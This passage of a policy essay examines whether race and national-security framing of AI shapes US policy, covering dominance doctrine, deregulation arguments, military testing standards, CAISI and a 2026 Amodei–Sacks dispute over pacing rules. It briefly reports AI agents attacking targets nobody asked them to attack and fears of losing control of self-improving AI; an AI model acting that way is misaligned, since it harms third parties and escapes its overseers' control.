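| Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells | One use of "control", and perhaps an example of macrosecuritization |
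| Guo and Zhang | Nothing for "safety", because the word doesn't appear |
| Schmid and colleagues | A risk that people can manage |
| Hung and colleagues | At most a brief mention, credited to the whole document |
| Carvão and colleagues | A high match with any description of human oversight |

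## Whether the wording affects policy

The wording of official documents would matter little if officials would have made the same decisions anyway. People who have written about its effects hold four main views: that talk of a race is accurate, that such talk serves to block regulation, that security language lowers the safety standards for military AI, and that security language is the practical way to make officials take hazards seriously.

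One person can hold several of these views. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that democracies must stay ahead of China, that AI's dangers are a matter of national security, and that companies like his need binding rules.

### Race language as an accurate description

On this view, officials talk about a race because there is one, and because winning it would make the country safer. The reasoning has four steps:

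1. AI systems will soon do most of the research that improves AI.
2. Whoever reaches that point first will improve faster than everyone else, so a small lead will grow.
3. The leader can turn its lead into weapons, defenses and economic strength that nobody else can match.
4. It is therefore safer for the United States to lead than for China to, and a lead also gives American developers time to make their systems safe.

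*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the first three steps the "dominance doctrine". It quotes Amodei's statement that companies in democracies "must have better models than those in China if we want to prevail". The fourth step draws heavily on Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that a "healthy lead" would let the United States "cash in" part of it for safety. With a six-month lead, for example, an American company could spend four months testing a model and still release it first.

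The best evidence for this view is that rivals are advancing. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* reports that the gap in performance between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. In 2026 CAISI judged that a leading Chinese model was about six months behind.

But the same figures make the lead less useful as a safeguard, because a company that is barely ahead can't slow down for long without losing its lead. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) add that a lead helps only if the leader uses it to improve safety, and that the Trump administration has shown little concern for alignment. Their criticism of the administration is a little unfair, since NSPM-11 requires controllable systems, though only for the AI that security agencies adopt. They also warn that the United States might lose the race, that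 China might start a war to avoid losing it, and that an American monopoly could help a dictator at home.

Amadori and colleagues point out that the doctrine also assumes the winner can control the AI it has built. If that is wrong, the country that wins the race will only be the first to lose control. Evidence that China is catching up therefore doesn't establish that American leadership is a safeguard.

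### How much of the race is a fiction?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, doubts that the United States and China are even in the race that Americans describe. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of China racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They add that some of these people probably believe the story, that others may be exaggerating, and that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people can.

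China's behavior gives this argument some support. Rendall and colleagues see no public signs that Beijing is trying to reach superintelligence first, and none of the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. Washington doesn't behave much like a government that thinks it is racing for survival either. It has repeatedly loosened its export controls, and it now lets Nvidia ship its powerful H200 AI chips to China under certain conditions.

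China has said publicly that it wants to lead in AI. Its 2017 national AI plan set a goal of becoming the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. In 2018 Xi Jinping told officials to take the "high ground in critical and core AI technologies", as quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. Both statements were public before the US intelligence agencies wrote about a "global race" in January 2019, so the agencies did not invent the competition.

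The two sides are partly arguing about different races. A country could lead the world in AI by having the best factories, exports and drones, without trying to build a superintelligence or dominate anyone permanently. China's 2030 goal therefore refutes the claim that there is no competition, but not Ó hÉigeartaigh's narrower claim about superintelligence. His claim is hard to prove because it depends on a lack of public evidence, and a government might keep a superintelligence program secret. Alibaba's chief executive has also called artificial general intelligence the company's main objective, though the government may not share that goal.

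US intelligence agencies had good grounds for writing that China aims to lead in AI by 2030. The AI Action Plan describes a "race to achieve global dominance," which claims more than the public evidence about China supports.

Describing AI development as a race could help cause one. If Chinese leaders conclude from American speeches that Washington is racing for permanent dominance, they may decide that they have to race too.

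### Race language as an argument against rules

*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that describing AI development as a race affects politics whether or not the description is accurate. Once a politician or company equates AI leadership with national survival, any rule that might slow a developer looks like help for China, and a policy choice with several reasonable answers becomes a test of patriotism. Legislators drop or weaken the rule and expect to deal with the problems after the race. Abiri sums up this attitude as "win first, tidy up later" and calls the bargain the "Regulation Sacrifice".

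The companies argue this way in their submissions on the AI Action Plan. In March 2025 OpenAI told the government that state AI laws could undermine national security. Google also cited national security when it asked for a federal law to override state laws on the most advanced models. Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". That May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, and its supporters warned that the country would otherwise lose the race.

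Abiri argues that the bargain makes sense only if a technological lead lasts, rules slow innovation, and deregulation makes the country safer overall. The shrinking gap with China is strong evidence against a lasting lead. His case on innovation is weaker because much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules, and AI may be different.

The best reply to Abiri is that the proposed ban on state AI laws never became law, even though its supporters made the AI race argument as strongly as they could. Trump's officials did later set up a task force to challenge state laws in court.

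Politicians also use the AI race to argue for rules. Democrats in Congress have said that well-designed safeguards would help the United States lead. Biden's 2024 memorandum and Trump's replacement gave the race about equal weight. Only Biden's included tests of companies' models, so concern about falling behind can't explain the difference.

Companies would probably resist costly rules even if China had no AI industry. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. That dispute was about Facebook's size and had little to do with an AI race. Talk of rivalry with China may make a company's case more persuasive, but Facebook had its own reasons to oppose a breakup.

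### Lower standards for military AI

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute examine how describing AI as an arms race affects safety engineering. In most dangerous industries, society decides how much risk it will accept, and engineers have to show that a system stays below that level. They give the example of Chauncey Starr, an American engineer who had helped build the first atomic bombs. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, or five a year in a town of 50,000.

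Nobody has agreed on such a limit for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and some safety organizations have used their own judgments instead, and have cited the supposed race with China to justify accepting more risk. They say these groups also borrow engineering terms, such as "safety case" and "red-teaming", and give them looser meanings. The armed forces can then adopt a system that appears to meet a standard but doesn't. Enemies can exploit its weaknesses, and because civilian engineers sometimes copy military standards, the lower level of safety can spread to civilian systems.

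If the Navy wanted AI to steer a ship, a traditional safety team would list the ways the ship could hit something, estimate how likely each one is, and compare the total with an agreed limit. Experts who spent a week trying to trick the software might find some serious faults, but they wouldn't get a probability to compare with that limit.

The strongest evidence appeared after their article. In his January 2026 memorandum, Hegseth justified looser testing rules by the need to move fast enough to win the race. This is better evidence than two coinciding trends because the official himself gave the race as his reason.

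There are two good replies to this argument. First, the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons still requires realistic testing and senior review, and NSPM-11 requires reliable systems, so officials have not abandoned assurance. Second, Starr's limit was meant for civilian power stations. Khlaaf and Myers West themselves report that he thought military organizations judge risk differently from democratic governments because they put the survival of the state first. The Pentagon may accept more danger than a power company would, but that doesn't prove AI has lowered its standards. Better evidence would be a system the Pentagon accepted under a looser limit than it had applied to an earlier one. Outsiders would struggle to find such a case because the Pentagon keeps many test results secret.

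### Security language as the practical route

Many people who worry about AI hazards deliberately describe them as national security problems because security agencies have money, technical staff and the president's attention. An official who would ignore a memo on "AI safety" may read one about a threat to the country and order tests. An office set up to test models for dangerous abilities can also check whether they act without instructions.

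In 2023, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, warned Congress of "extraordinarily grave threats to U.S. national security" within two or three years. In its 2025 submission on the AI Action Plan, Anthropic supported American "dominance" in AI and also asked the government to build the capacity to assess any powerful model quickly. The plan, published four months later, gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) a leading role in such tests.

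CAISI is probably the best evidence for this approach. It might not have survived under Trump with its original name, the AI Safety Institute. With a new name and more emphasis on security, it has continued to test American models.

Officials tend to take up only the part of a danger that involves an enemy. Trump's June 2026 order, for example, assigns tasks on hackers but none on hazards that involve no enemy. Warning about loss of control in the language of security may therefore lead to a well-funded program against foreign hackers that doesn't address loss of control.

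The October 2026 guidance on "control incidents" is an exception, but officials may have written it more because of the recent break-ins by American AI agents than because of anyone's choice of words.

### What would count as evidence

Suppose a president starts calling loss of control over AI a threat to national security, and Congress triples CAISI's budget two months later. The larger budget would count as an effect on policy, as would a new legal duty, a deadline or a binding rule, but another speech would not.

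To show that the new wording led to CAISI's budget increase, a researcher would have to check that Congress hadn't already planned the increase and that no accident in the meantime had caused widespread alarm. It would also help to compare CAISI with a similar office whose description hadn't changed. If both budgets tripled, the new wording probably wasn't the reason. The best evidence would be notes or testimony in which legislators said the new description had changed their minds. Even then, the wording might not be the cause, because officials often decide what to do first and choose the words afterward.

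The documents provide six cases in which the wording changed and a researcher can look for an effect.

| Change in wording | What happened next | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025: Trump's first AI order emphasizes dominance | NSM-25 stays in force for about 16 months | Little immediate effect on that rule |
| 2025: the AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI | Testing agreements continue and expand | The work outlasted the name |
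| January 2026: Hegseth calls slowness the greater risk | A board can waive testing rules | A possible effect, but Hegseth may have wanted fewer rules anyway |
| March 2026: the threat assessment has two hazard sentences | The June order has no hazard tasks | No visible effect |
| September 2026: the Accord mentions models that hack | Companies accept dates for hiring auditors | Correlation only, because the breaches could explain both |
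| September 2026: "Super Intelligence" replaces "AI" | No known change in budgets or powers | Too early to judge |

None of these cases shows that wording alone changed a policy. Hegseth's memorandum comes closest because he gave his reason, but he introduced the new wording and the new procedure in the same document.

The renaming of AI may prove the most useful test, because for once the wording changed while the subject stayed the same. If Congress starts to treat ordinary software as more dangerous or more valuable because officials call it "Super Intelligence", that would be good evidence that wording affects policy. Researchers would still have to separate the name's effect from that of the Accord, which Trump signed on the same day.

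Wording most obviously affects policy when a label has legal consequences. Anthropic went to court after Hegseth moved to label it a "supply-chain risk". The wording of a threat assessment has no such consequences, so a company would have no reason to sue over it.

### Amodei and Sacks, November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Amodei proposed binding rules for the companies that build the most advanced AI. David Sacks, who co-signed the AI Action Plan as Trump's adviser, called the proposal "regulatory capture", according to *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). The term means that an industry controls the rules that should restrain it, often to keep out competitors. Some news outlets describe Sacks as a current adviser and others as a former one, so his opinion isn't necessarily the government's.

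Amodei had begun the argument in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and might outrun people's ability to control it. The second was the Hugging Face breach, in which a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

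In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and audits, independent evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a slower pace overall. The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one. He also wanted the government to have power to block training or releases, but he opposed a general pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

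Sacks had said in September that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" and that safety was the developers' job, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. He was willing to see companies slow down voluntarily. But he wanted them disciplined through product liability, meaning lawsuits over harm, rather than through a system of government approval, Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*.

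| Speaker | Danger described | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | People use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons | Adversary's tool |
| Amodei | Developers lose control of a model | Own-system hazard |
| Amodei | Authoritarian states build powerful AI first | Race |
| Sacks | Rules burden small developers and favor rich ones | None of the seven |

Amodei cited AI's dangers to argue for rules and the race with China to argue against a pause. Sacks's reported objection to regulation in this case was about competition between American companies and didn't depend on China. This doesn't fit well with Abiri's theory, because Sacks was one of the main contributors to "Winning the Race". Trump did cite the race that September to explain why he had been reluctant to act.

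Sacks's charge has some substance. In October he objected to a draft bill, written by Anthropic, that would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his estimate that today's leading models use roughly 10²⁷, a hundred times more. As computing gets cheaper, many smaller companies could exceed the bill's threshold. If complying cost $10 million a year, a company with a $10 billion budget would spend 0.1% of it, while a startup with $20 million would spend half its money.

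In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) distrusts Amodei for a different reason. He agrees that commercial competition is dangerous and that regulation shapes what companies do. But he points out that Anthropic is currently winning the AI race, and he doubts that the industry should police itself.

Other parts of the proposal are hard to explain as capture. Companies that want friendly rules usually ask Congress to override stricter state laws and protect them from lawsuits. In passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei wants states to remain free to go further in most areas and says that obeying the new law shouldn't shield a company from liability. He also rejects Sacks's view that liability is enough. Amodei has the better argument for the largest dangers, because a company can't pay for damage that exceeds its assets, and a lawsuit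 comes only after the harm.

Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before using a new model to improve the next one, but it wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. It is also delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, ridicules the 14 days and supposes that AI might need six more generations to reach a critical level. On that assumption, the voluntary waits would total 12 weeks and the legal ones 12 to 18 months. Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and only the legal waits come close to that. The real delay would be shorter in both cases, because researchers could keep working with older models. The difference between the voluntary and legal waits may show that Anthropic isn't serious, or that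 no company wants to stop for long while its competitors continue.

OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a similar appeal on the same day, warning that even a perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control". Three large companies were now describing their own products as hazards, in plainer words than any US threat assessment has used.

So far these warnings have not produced a law. The September appeals met "political intransigence" (PBS News, *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*, 2026), and the November plan got a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic (Terry, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, 2026). The voluntary Accord came about two weeks after the September essay, and Amodei notes that it recommends steps similar to his. But the breaches had alarmed officials and voters too, so the timing doesn't show that the essay led to the Accord.

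Sacks wrote in October that some of the draft bill's ideas [could be reasonable](https://247wallst.com/cards/xpost-01m55b9spzrxvkttz2r2g9pffb) if they applied only to true frontier companies.
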